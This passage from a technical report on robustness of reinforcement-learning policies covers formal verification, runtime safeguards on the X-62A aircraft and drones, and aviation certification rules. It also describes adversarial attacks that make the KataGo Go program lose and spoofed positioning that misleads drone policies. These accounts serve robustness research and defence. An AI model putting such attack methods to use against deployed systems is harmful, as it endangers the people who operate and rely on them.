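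Long runs cause the same trouble as deep networks, because the set of possible states after one step is the starting point for the next. Verifying a hundred decisions by a three-layer network is like verifying a single pass through 300 layers, with the machine's motion in between. Wu and colleagues stop at 15 steps. An invariant set would remove the time limit, if someone could find one. Alternatively, a vehicle could repeat a short proof as it drives. Wu and colleagues note that their search can stop at any moment and return the largest ε it has certified so far. However, the search starts from a known state, and a moving vehicle can only estimate its state.

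A proof about a machine is also only as reliable as the model it uses. CORA needs the equations of motion, and the method of Wu and colleagues needs a simulator that predicts the outcome of every action. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee can fail if the real system differs from the model. They point to methods that fit a model so that its sets of possible states contain all the measurements from the real system. Such a model accounts for errors already observed, but a worn part or unusual weather could still make the system behave in ways the model doesn't cover.

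Finally, a proof doesn't cover disturbances outside the set it assumes. Everett and colleagues suggest taking ε from the sensor's data sheet, for example two standard deviations of its error, which covers about 95% of readings if the errors follow a normal distribution. That is far too little for a long run, because if the errors are independent, the chance that 100 readings in a row all stay inside the set is only 0.6%. Five standard deviations would leave out fewer than one reading in a million, but the larger set loosens the bounds and makes a method like CARRL more conservative.

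A perturbation set can still give some protection against disturbances it was not designed for. Everett and colleagues simulated pedestrians who deliberately steered into the robot's path, although CARRL allows only for errors in their measured position. This allowance made the robot keep farther away, and it collided less often. The certificate does not cover this result, which was only observed in tests.

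## Systems in operation and the safeguards around them

Operating experience can reveal failures that simulations and proofs miss, because the machine encounters whatever its real sensors, motors and surroundings produce. But operators who let a learned policy control dangerous equipment usually keep a pilot or a backup controller ready, which makes it hard to tell how much of the safety comes from the policy. The policy itself may not need to be robust if a simple, trusted component can always take over in time.

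### Learned policies in fighter aircraft

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that experimental software can fly. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates it, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the programme that put learned agents on board. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the agents taught themselves dogfighting (close-range air combat) in billions of simulations, a description that fits reinforcement learning. Flight tests began in late 2022, and the agents flew 21 missions before their first dogfights.

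When a neural network flies an aircraft, a bad command could overstress the airframe, take the aircraft out of its test area or cause a collision. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes an automatic monitor that returns control to a safety pilot when the aircraft exceeds any of several limits, such as the structural limits of its control surfaces. Separate safeguards handle collisions and geofences, the boundaries the aircraft must not cross. The monitor's limits can also be used in training, by ending a simulated episode as soon as the agent breaks one.

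Edwards Air Force Base reports that the safety pilots could switch off the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. This is more informative than a report that the aircraft landed safely, because it helps separate the policy's performance from the safeguard's. However, it covers only the pilots' use of the switch during the dogfights, so the automatic monitor could still have intervened. The Air Force also kept the results of the first dogfights secret. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the earlier flights but some differences from the simulations.

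An accident record alone is weak evidence of how safe a policy is when the policy operates with a safeguard. Suppose a policy gives a dangerous command once in 100 flying hours and the safeguard catches 99% of them. The accident rate will be one per 10,000 hours, the same as for a policy that is a hundred times safer and flies without a safeguard. Telling the two apart requires a log of the safeguard's interventions. If the operator decides which failures to publish, outsiders may not even have a reliable accident rate.

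The early flights also left out many disturbances. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an experimental test pilot, notes that the X-62A had not yet combined its agents with real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, AI agents did use live data from an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, counts 27 intercepts in eight flights. Even 27 attempts without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Kohler gives no figures for the sensor's errors or their effect on the agents.

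In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the standard fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot on board switch between human and AI control. Neither DARPA nor Kohler describes how developers trained these newer agents, so the 2026 flights may not be evidence about reinforcement learning. DARPA eventually wants human pilots to direct teams of uncrewed aircraft. Those aircraft will have no pilot on board to take control, so test flights with a pilot on board cannot show that they will be safe.

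### A superhuman Go program and its attackers

KataGo provides a different kind of evidence because anyone can download it, attack it and count how often it loses. It plays Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. It learned mainly by playing against itself and chooses each move by combining a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. With 64 search steps per move, it already plays better than any human.

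*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes an earlier attack that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games, even when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. The attacker is another learned policy, trained against a frozen copy of KataGo whose network it could query but not inspect. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, while KataGo does not detect the danger. The attacker is otherwise weak and loses to human amateurs.

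KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, in which some practice games started from positions typical of the attack. The new version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against it, and one won 65% of games at 4,096 search steps. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that this attacker's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 steps. Another attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 steps.

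Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. One was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table gives win rates for attackers trained against each version:

| Version under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
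|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on more attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table can't be used to rank the defences because the search budgets differ, but every defended version still lost often to a new attacker. The versions with KataGo's original type of network lost often even with far more search than they need for superhuman play, whereas the vision transformer needs about 32,000 steps per move just to match top human players. The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, a fresh attacker won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. That attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program.

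A later network design gave a more hopeful result, but the evidence is weaker. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated transformer layers with the convolutional layers that KataGo uses. On 24 games from the original attack, this reduced the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. They trained the network on human games instead of by reinforcement learning, and tested it on recorded games instead of against a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is easy, so the result does not show how the network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

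KataGo's losses are closer to the effect of an environment disturbance, such as an intruder that manoeuvres in a way the aircraft's designers never expected. They are not evidence about false sensor readings, because KataGo always receives the true board position. The losses show that superhuman average performance does not guarantee robustness, and that adversarial training can teach a defence against particular attacks without teaching the general idea behind them. Amateur players, by contrast, easily learn to recognise the rings. Changing the network without reference to any attacker also failed, so the results do not favour intrinsic robustness either.

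Ordinary operation is less hostile than these tests, in which an attacker plays thousands of practice games to find a policy's weakness. Natural disturbances such as weather are not chosen to exploit the policy, and a system's operator can restrict access to it. However, some attacks work without such a search. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 steps without having trained against it, and a human expert could reproduce several of the attacks by hand.

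### Monitor, switch and backup

If even a superhuman policy has hidden weaknesses, developers may do better to assume it will sometimes fail and add a safeguard. F-16s already have such a safeguard for human pilots. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents, partly because pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*). An automatic system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and when it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

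A safeguard for a learned policy can repeat a similar loop many times a second:

1. The monitor predicts whether the backup manoeuvre could still keep the system within its limits.
2. If it could, with some margin, the switch passes on the policy's command.
3. If the margin has run out, the switch sends the backup's command instead, until the system is well inside its limits again.

The backup can be a simple, conservative controller that engineers understand well. The safety argument depends only on the monitor, the switch and the backup working correctly, so nobody has to verify the large network that gives the ordinary commands.

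Singletary and colleagues built such a safeguard, Guardrails, for the X-62A. It needs a model of the aircraft, a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight, and a function h that is zero or positive whenever the aircraft is within its limits. It also needs a smaller set of states that the aircraft never leaves while the backup is in control. A second function, h_b, is zero or positive inside that set. The monitor simulates the backup for T seconds from the current state x and calculates

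h_I(x) = min{ h_b at time T, the lowest h at any time from 0 to T }

If h_I(x) is at least zero, the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits for T seconds and then hold it in a safe state indefinitely.

Suppose an aircraft is 600 metres below its altitude ceiling and climbing at 100 metres per second. The backup reduces the climb rate by 10 metres per second every second, so levelling off takes 10 seconds and 500 metres. That leaves a margin of 100 metres, which the aircraft would use up if it climbed for one more second before the backup started.

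Guardrails takes over gradually by mixing the backup's commands with those of the pilot or policy. A number λ sets the mix, from 0, where the pilot or policy has full control, to 1, where the backup does. As the margin shrinks, λ rises, so the aircraft can fly close to its limits without sudden changes of control.

In five flights, the Air Force tested Guardrails in 14 scenarios, with limits on acceleration, altitude and position. The pilot tried to break the limits, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within them every time. This is good evidence that the safeguard works on a real aircraft against bad commands. But the commands came from a human, and a policy might fail in ways that a test pilot would not think to try. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations in which a related safeguard supervises a flight controller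 trained by reinforcement learning. The X-62A flights of April 2026 also included safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within set limits, according to Kohler, who gives no results.

The argument for safeguards depends on having a safe backup. An aircraft with enough height can usually return to level flight, but a humanoid robot halfway up a staircase may fall if it suddenly stops. Even level flight is unsafe for an aircraft on a collision course, where the right manoeuvre depends on what the other aircraft does. A backup for this case has to solve much of the policy's original problem, so it is no longer simple.

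False readings can also defeat a safeguard. Suppose the altimeter in the example reads 150 metres too low. The aircraft is really 450 metres below its ceiling, but the monitor calculates a margin of 100 metres. If the backup starts then, the aircraft overshoots by 50 metres, although the monitor, switch and backup all work as designed. The policy and its safeguard can therefore fail together, and the 99% catch rate assumed earlier would not apply to such faults.

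Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from the margin. With an allowance of 150 metres, the backup would have started in time. But the safeguard then also needs a disturbance set, with the same weakness against frozen sensors. A second sensor that fails for different reasons gives better protection. The safety pilots in the X-62A provide similar protection because they can also look out of the window.

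### Small drones with degraded satellite positioning

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested safeguards that had to rely on the same faulty positions as the policy. In the simulation, about 65 delivery drones flew on crossing and merging routes. Each drone's policy decided once a second whether to slow down, keep its speed or speed up. Zongo and Wei trained the policy by PPO with accurate positions, and counted a near-collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres of each other.

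They then degraded the satellite positioning. In cities, buildings can block or reflect the signals, and an attacker can jam or fake them. If s is the true state, the policy receives

o = (1 − R)s + Rξ

where R is the severity of the degradation, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a false state chosen by an attacker. The attacker makes drones appear farther apart and less likely to meet than they really are. The false state can differ from the truth by up to 60 metres in each position coordinate and 2 metres per second in speed, so the error in each coordinate is at most 60R metres.

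The safeguard has no access to R, so it uses an assumed maximum, R_max, to calculate the most dangerous true state consistent with the readings. With R_max = 0.7, the calculation shifts each drone's reported position up to 42 metres towards the other drone in each coordinate and increases their reported closing speed.

Zongo and Wei compared two ways of using this worst case. Action filtering checks the policy's action against a hand-written safety rule and replaces any action that breaks the rule with the nearest one that complies. Observation filtering gives the policy the worst-case state instead of the reading and does not change the action the policy chooses.

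The rule for action filtering uses the margin

h = d² − 100² − αdc

where d is the distance between two drones, c is the speed at which they are closing, and α sets how much the closing speed counts. At each step, h may fall by at most 20%. When two drones are closing at 20 metres per second, h reaches zero at a distance of about 110 metres if α is 1 second, 162 metres if it is 5, and 424 metres if it is 20. A larger α therefore makes the filter intervene earlier.

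Action filtering barely reduced near-collisions, and with α = 20 seconds the results were worse than without it. With R_max = 1, the filter changed almost every decision when the degradation was mild, also without benefit. This confirms the worry that a safeguard can take over so often that the policy becomes useless. Zongo and Wei explain that the filter predicts only one second ahead, while the policy has learned to resolve conflicts over many seconds, so the filter interrupts manoeuvres that would have worked. Its prediction also assumes that the other drone keeps its speed, although that drone is making its own decisions.

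Observation filtering worked much better. The table gives near-collisions per simulated run, with R_max = 0.7 and α = 5 seconds:

| Severity R | No filter | Observation filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all the levels tested, near-collisions fell by 90%. The filter helped even at R = 1, where errors could reach 60 metres but the filter allowed for only 42. But with a much lower allowance, R_max = 0.1, it gave little protection once R reached 0.25.

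With accurate positioning, near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per run, which Zongo and Wei attribute to excessive caution. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the total rose from about two near-collisions to eight, and chance could explain some of the increase. If the increase is real, a safeguard that is always on could make the drones less safe on the many days when nothing is wrong.

The comparison complicates the case for a simple override, because the action filter, which could replace the policy's actions, prevented almost no near-collisions, while the observation filter, which left decisions to the policy, prevented most of them. Observation filtering works only if the policy responds well to observations of danger, so it would not help a policy whose actions don't depend on its observations. Zongo and Wei point out that action filtering has a formal guarantee, which observation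 filtering lacks. Yet near-collisions continued with action filtering, so the conditions of that guarantee cannot all have held in the simulation.

The action filter in this study used a simple rule, could choose only among three speed changes and supervised a policy that had trained without it, so the study does not show that action filters are ineffective in general. The drones' heading data were also always accurate. An attacker who could falsify those data might make a head-on encounter look like a crossing, and Zongo and Wei acknowledge that this could defeat observation filtering.

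### Planning added after training

The planner of Herremans and colleagues, mentioned earlier as a borderline case, takes the trained policy's action at each step as a starting point and searches for a better one:

1. It uses a learned model of the environment to predict what would follow from each candidate action.
2. It shifts every predicted state, within a set radius, in the direction that most lowers its estimated value.
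3. It stops a prediction early if several versions of the learned model disagree, because the model is then probably unreliable.
4. It adjusts the actions to do as well as possible in these pessimistic futures, and carries out the first one.

Herremans and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They changed the arm's damping and gearing, and Hopper's mass and friction. The planner reduced the resulting loss of return in every test. Planning without the pessimistic shifts often gave no benefit, which suggests that the pessimism matters more than the extra computation. Without step 3, the return on the robot arm fell below that of the original policy, because the planner exploited errors in the learned model.

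Planning is too slow for real-time control of Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. On four powerful graphics processors, planning 20 steps ahead took between 0.09 and 0.15 seconds per action, but Hopper needs a new action every 0.008 seconds. A simulation can pause during planning, but a real hopping robot would fall over. The main Hopper settings used 40 steps, which would take even longer. Planning five steps ahead for the robot arm took only 0.014 to 0.024 seconds, so the method may suit slower machines or simpler tasks.

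The planner also has no formal guarantee, as Herremans and colleagues acknowledge. Its estimates come from the original policy's value network, which assumes normal conditions after the planning horizon. Because each plan starts from the observed state, a false sensor reading would affect the planner as well as the policy. The method addresses changes in the environment and was not tested with disturbed observations.

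### A humanoid robot without a runtime filter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) at the California Institute of Technology use a safeguard during training and remove it before operation. They worked with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that could damage itself or its surroundings if it fell. A runtime filter is hard to use on such a robot because it needs accurate state estimates, which noisy sensors do not provide, and uses some of the robot's limited computing power.

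The method starts with a function h that measures the distance to a limit, such as the gap between the robot and an obstacle. The velocity v has to satisfy

∇h · v ≥ −αh

For a robot moving straight at an obstacle, this means its speed must not exceed α times the gap. With α = 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 1 metre away, but at only 0.5 metres per second from 25 centimetres. During training, a filter changes any unsafe velocity to the nearest safe one. Each correction also reduces the policy's reward, and larger corrections reduce it more, so the policy learns to propose safe velocities itself.

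Yang and colleagues first tested the approach on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They measured success in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with a runtime filter | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the filter but without the safety reward came to depend on the filter, and did worse than the ordinary policy when the filter was removed. Training with a safeguard can thus help create a weakness that the safeguard then hides. Adding the safety reward largely fixed this, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

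Most of the improvement over ordinary training seems to come from the reward. Training with the reward alone gave 91.9%, and adding the filter raised that by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. The combination had a clearer advantage when Yang and colleagues added random errors to the agent's movement. Without a runtime filter, the agent trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the reward alone.

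The policy for the humanoid then ran on the real robot without further training. A camera located obstacles, and the robot steered around them even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It climbed stairs indoors and outdoors without seeing the steps, using only measurements from its own body. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot climbed up and down with this policy but caught its feet and stumbled with one trained without the safety terms.

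Much of this robustness is intrinsic under this report's definition. The robot ran without an outside filter, and the safety limits specify where it may go, not which sensor errors it must tolerate. The robustness does not fit the definition perfectly because the researchers also varied the simulated physics at random during training, so they had to choose which disturbances to include.

The humanoid had no runtime filter to correct its mistakes, so its success is better evidence about its policy than a supervised flight would be. But Yang and colleagues do not report a failure rate for their hardware demonstrations. In the simulated task, where they did count failures, the policy was still much safer with the filter than without it. Their results support keeping a filter wherever practical, and training the policy to act safely in case the filter fails.

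## What standards and safety cases require before approval

Yang and colleagues' humanoid experiments suggest that a developer can often supply both a robust policy and a safeguard. An approval body faces a harder decision when a developer offers a good safeguard around a policy known to be fragile. If intrinsic robustness is a prerequisite, the body must refuse approval. European aviation guidance comes close to setting that prerequisite because it requests evidence that the trained model itself is stable and robust, but it does not require the model to have become robust without adversarial training.

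### The argument for a prerequisite

The case for refusing rests on four premises:

- Nobody can list in advance all the disturbances that a policy will encounter in use.
- Errors compound over a sequence of actions.
- Approval depends on behaviour across the whole operational domain.
- Outside safeguards have gaps.

The conclusion is that the policy must be robust by itself, without relying on a list of disturbances or on a safeguard.

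No list of disturbances is complete, but a developer may only need to show that the missing ones are rare or mild. Incomplete lists also weaken the argument for relying on intrinsic robustness, because nobody can test a policy against unlisted disturbances, whether its robustness comes from a smooth network or from training against an attacker.

Young and Pugeault's experiments showed that compounding occurs only for some combinations of policy and environment. Slow compounding can help a safeguard by leaving it time to act. The weaving aircraft is a worse case, because a monitor that checks only the next second may detect the danger too late.

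Requiring good behaviour across the whole operational domain is a regulatory choice. An approval body could instead accept a good average record, or performance no worse than a human pilot's, although an average can hide a condition in which the system always fails. Developers also help set the size of the domain. If a policy does badly in heavy rain, they can meet the requirement by excluding heavy rain, but they must then add a safeguard that detects the rain and hands over control.

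That safeguards have gaps is a fact about the particular safeguards that researchers have tested. The argument needs something stronger, which is that the gaps are too large for the intended use. How large is too large is again a policy choice, but arithmetic shows which gaps matter most. Suppose a policy gives p dangerous commands per hour. A fraction β of them come from faults that also defeat the safeguard, such as a wrong reading from a shared sensor, and the safeguard misses a fraction q of the rest. The accident rate per hour is

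p [ β + (1 − β) q ]

With p = 0.01 and β = q = 0.001, the rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Making the safeguard perfect against all the other commands (q = 0) halves it to 10⁻⁵. Certification guidance for large aeroplanes sets a target of roughly 10⁻⁵ per hour for a "major" failure and 10⁻⁹ for a "catastrophic" one, so the system with q = 0 would just meet the first target and miss the second by a factor of 10,000. The developer could close the gap by making the policy 10,000 times less likely to give a dangerous command, or by making shared faults 10,000 times rarer, for example by giving the safeguard its own sensor.

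Aviation authorities do not normally assign probabilities to design errors in software, so these figures only illustrate how the risks combine. They support the narrower conclusion that a policy must withstand the disturbances that also make its safeguard fail. How robust it must be to those disturbances depends on how much risk is acceptable.

The argument does not show that this robustness must be intrinsic. If a wrong altitude reading causes both the policy and the safeguard to fail, a developer could train the policy against wrong altitude readings. Supporting intrinsic robustness would require evidence that policies trained without a disturbance set cope better with unforeseen disturbances than policies trained with one. Korkmaz found some cases of this, but the performance of most of her ordinary policies also collapsed when the input image changed.

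### What EASA asks of a trained model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has published its most detailed expectations in a concept paper on machine learning. Its second version, Issue 02, appeared on 6 March 2024, according to Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The paper is not law, and EASA does not regard it as definitive guidance, but the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. These are its main objectives on stability, robustness and generalisation:

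| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set metrics and acceptable levels for the model's stability and robustness |
| LM-04 and LM-14 | Give numerical bounds on how well the model generalises, then verify them with test data |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, for example when training data or random starting weights change |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability across its whole operational design domain |
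| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Verify stability and robustness again for the version that will run on the aircraft |

The operational design domain is the range of conditions for the component that contains the model, while the operational domain applies to the whole system. EASA uses "stability" to mean a trained model's response to expected fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise. "Robustness" covers harsher conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera, inputs unlike the training data, and adversarial cases that do not follow from the requirements but might disrupt the model. Researchers include both when they discuss the robustness of policies.

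LM-12 and LM-13 apply to the model itself, so a developer cannot meet them just by showing that the complete aircraft is safe. But they do not specify how the model should be made robust. EASA even suggests a form of adversarial training, in which the developer uses optimisation tools to search for harmful inputs, adds them to the data and retrains the model.

The applicant also proposes the acceptable levels, although the disturbances used to test stability should represent the operational design domain. Christensen and colleagues say in one place that EASA requires the perfect match between their Safety Net and its table, and in another that the match exceeds EASA's requirements. The second description fits these objectives better, since none of them requires a model without errors.

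LM-12 has a weakness when applied to a policy, because it concerns the effect of a disturbance on the model's output, and stable outputs are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe run. The car in the discussion of formal verification makes stable decisions nearly all the way to the obstacle but still brakes too late. Near a switch between left and right turns, a good policy must sometimes change its output when the input changes only slightly. LM-12 permits an applicant to choose a metric that follows whole runs, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft, but doesn't require it.

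EASA expects evidence of stability across the whole domain, but for performance it expects coverage of all pairs of domain parameters. ACAS Xu has seven state variables, which form 21 pairs. If each variable is divided into ten bands, the pairs give 2,100 combinations to cover, compared with ten million for all seven variables together. A test plan based on pairs could miss a failure that requires three unusual conditions at once.

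### Why generalisation bounds are hard to supply

A model generalises well if its error in operation is close to its error during development. EASA calls the difference between them the generalisation gap, G, and asks for a guarantee of the form

P( G < ε ) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap, not the size of a disturbance, and δ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. One bound that EASA gives is

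G < √( [ d log(2N/d) + log(1/δ) ] / N )

where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that this family of models can label in every possible way. A more flexible family has a larger d and needs more data.

If d is 100,000, there are a million examples, and δ is 5%, the bound is 0.55. A model that errs on 1% of its training examples might then err on up to 56% of cases in operation. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

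A large separate test set can give a better bound, because that bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity. With a million independent test cases, the true error rate is, by a standard inequality, within 0.14 percentage points of the measured one at 95% confidence.

However, a policy's decisions are not independent, because each action affects the next observation. If a run lasts 1,000 steps, a million decisions amount to only 1,000 independent runs, and the same inequality then gives the share of failed runs to within about 4.3 percentage points. Such bounds also describe average performance under conditions like those in the test set, not the worst case, so a policy could meet them and still fail whenever a particular sensor freezes.

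### The applications that EASA excludes for now

Aviation authorities assign a component an assurance level from A to D when its failure would affect safety. Level A covers failures that could be catastrophic, typically with many deaths. Level B covers hazardous failures, which may kill or seriously injure a few people. Level C covers major failures, and level D covers minor ones.

EASA will at first accept only applications at levels C and D for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only level D for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. It says it is excluding the higher levels because there is little operating experience and no accepted way yet to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. EASA's first approvals will therefore not cover uses in which a failure of the learned component could kill, which are the uses that the claim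 about intrinsic robustness mainly concerns.

Engineers can ordinarily give a component a lower assurance level if an independent component protects against its failure. For now, EASA does not allow this for items within an "AI/ML constituent", the bounded group of hardware and software that contains the model and its pre- and post-processing. This seems to prevent a developer from packaging a network with its monitor and giving the network a lower assurance level because of the monitor. It is less clear how the restriction applies to a separate safeguard outside that group.

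EASA intends to revisit these temporary limits as experience grows. It also does not currently accept models that continue to learn in operation. A reinforcement learning policy would therefore have to stop learning before approval, which would at least ensure that the aircraft uses the same policy the developer tested.

### Reinforcement learning in the draft rules

Issue 02 defines reinforcement learning but leaves detailed treatment to a later version. EASA's first proposed rules, published in November 2025, cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning is to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

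In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, and opened it for ten weeks of comments. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the new version also covers Level 3 systems, which EASA classifies as advanced automation. The first rule proposal does not cover reinforcement learning, and in September 2026 it was still waiting for EASA's responses to public comments. A second proposal was due to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

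The UK Civil Aviation Authority's special condition *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* treats the existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for machine learning.

A developer might try to avoid the gap by distillation, which means training a supervised model to copy the policy's actions. EASA suggests something similar for unsupervised learning, where a supervised model can mirror the original and help to meet some objectives. But a perfect copy of a fragile policy is equally fragile, so the developer would still need evidence that the original policy's choices are safe.

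### ED-324 and ARP6983

EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and the American standards body SAE International are preparing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, though some papers use AS6983. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that ED-324 was unpublished, and that both it and EASA's concept paper addressed supervised models trained offline and covered only major and minor failures.

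The standard was still unfinished in 2026. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) call it "on-going" and say it does not cover unsupervised learning. Christensen and colleagues still called the American version forthcoming in August. None of these papers reports that the standard has added reinforcement learning, but EASA's newest draft guidance has added it.

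The helicopter paper shows how engineers might turn the standard's general objectives into requirements. The model estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, over 25 time steps. Valot and colleagues assume that it needs assurance level C and require the following:

- Performance: the average error must be less than 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and the model must explain more than 80% of the variation in weight.
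- Generalisation: with at least 99% probability, both measures across the whole domain must lie within 5% of their test values. The average error could therefore be up to 3.15% of the maximum weight.
- Stability: if every input changes by the smallest step the computer can represent, the output must change by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Robustness: no calculation inside the network may exceed its specified range for any allowed input.

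The last two requirements, "stability" and "robustness", concern rounding errors and numerical overflow. That scope may be reasonable for a paper about implementing the model on aircraft computers, but a developer could meet both requirements without showing that the model tolerates a faulty sensor, such as one that misreads altitude by 50 metres. An approval body would have to check which disturbances the two terms cover.

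Valot and colleagues met the robustness requirement by changing the network itself. To prevent overflow, they replaced its unbounded functions with ones that limit their output to a fixed range. They also specify a separate check, outside the model, that marks the estimate as invalid when the inputs leave the permitted domain. This domain can be narrower than the sensors' full range where data are scarce or the model behaves poorly.

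### The AI Act and road vehicles

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. The article allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. It also calls for measures against adversarial inputs where appropriate.

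Article 15 applies these duties to the whole system. It does not require the policy inside that system to be robust on its own, and a general rule requiring this would be hard to reconcile with the permission to use a backup.

Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, such as managing critical infrastructure, and in August 2027 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

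The Act does not apply Article 15 directly to certified aircraft, but lawmakers must take the article's requirements into account when they write aviation rules. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Article 15. The article's requirements will therefore reach aircraft developers through EASA's rules, whose guidance places more demands on the model itself than the article does.

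For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when no part is broken, for example because a camera misreads a shadow. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach assumes that nobody can list every disturbance in advance, but it does not require the learned policy to be intrinsically robust. The vehicle's function as a whole must be safe enough, so developers may improve the function, restrict where it operates, or hand control to the driver.

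### A safety case for a learned policy

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. It divides an overall claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for a test, proof or operating record to support. It also states its assumptions, so that a reviewer can look for situations in which they fail.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each goal to the reasoning and evidence behind it. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier assurance case of this kind for an ACAS Xu controller built as a Safety Net. The argument uses the table as the formal specification, so a controller that agrees with the table everywhere in the domain meets every requirement the table expresses. The case therefore depends on the table being correct and, like the Safety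 Net itself, does not cover false bearings.

A safety case for a learned collision-avoidance policy would need to cover more than agreement with a table. Its overall claim might be that the aircraft's risk of collision stays below an agreed limit in a specified type of airspace, with bearing errors of up to 3 degrees in normal operation. This table sketches how a developer might support it:

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | What could defeat it |
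|---|---|---|
| Normal bearing errors stay within 3 degrees | Flight recordings from the actual sensor | New weather, ageing parts or a frozen reading |
| The policy avoids other aircraft when readings are accurate | Simulated encounters that represent the whole airspace | An intruder that moves in a way missing from the simulator |
| It still avoids them when errors persist within 3 degrees | Proofs about whole encounters, and attacks that plan over many steps | A flaw in the model of the aircraft's motion |
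| The safeguard acts in time when an error is larger | Tests with deliberately faulty sensors, and an independent source of position | A fault that affects both sources |
| The network on the aircraft behaves like the tested one | Comparison of their outputs on the same inputs | Rounding or compression that changes a close decision |
| Experience in service agrees with the assumptions | Logs of near-collisions and safeguard interventions | Missing records, or too few flight hours |

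The claim about persistent errors within 3 degrees depends on the policy's own robustness. A proof would support this claim equally well whether the developer used ordinary training, a Lipschitz network or adversarial training. The training method still matters to a reviewer who asks about errors just beyond 3 degrees, because a policy fitted closely to that limit may deteriorate quickly once errors exceed it. Tests at 4, 5 and 10 degrees would address that concern more directly than a required training method.

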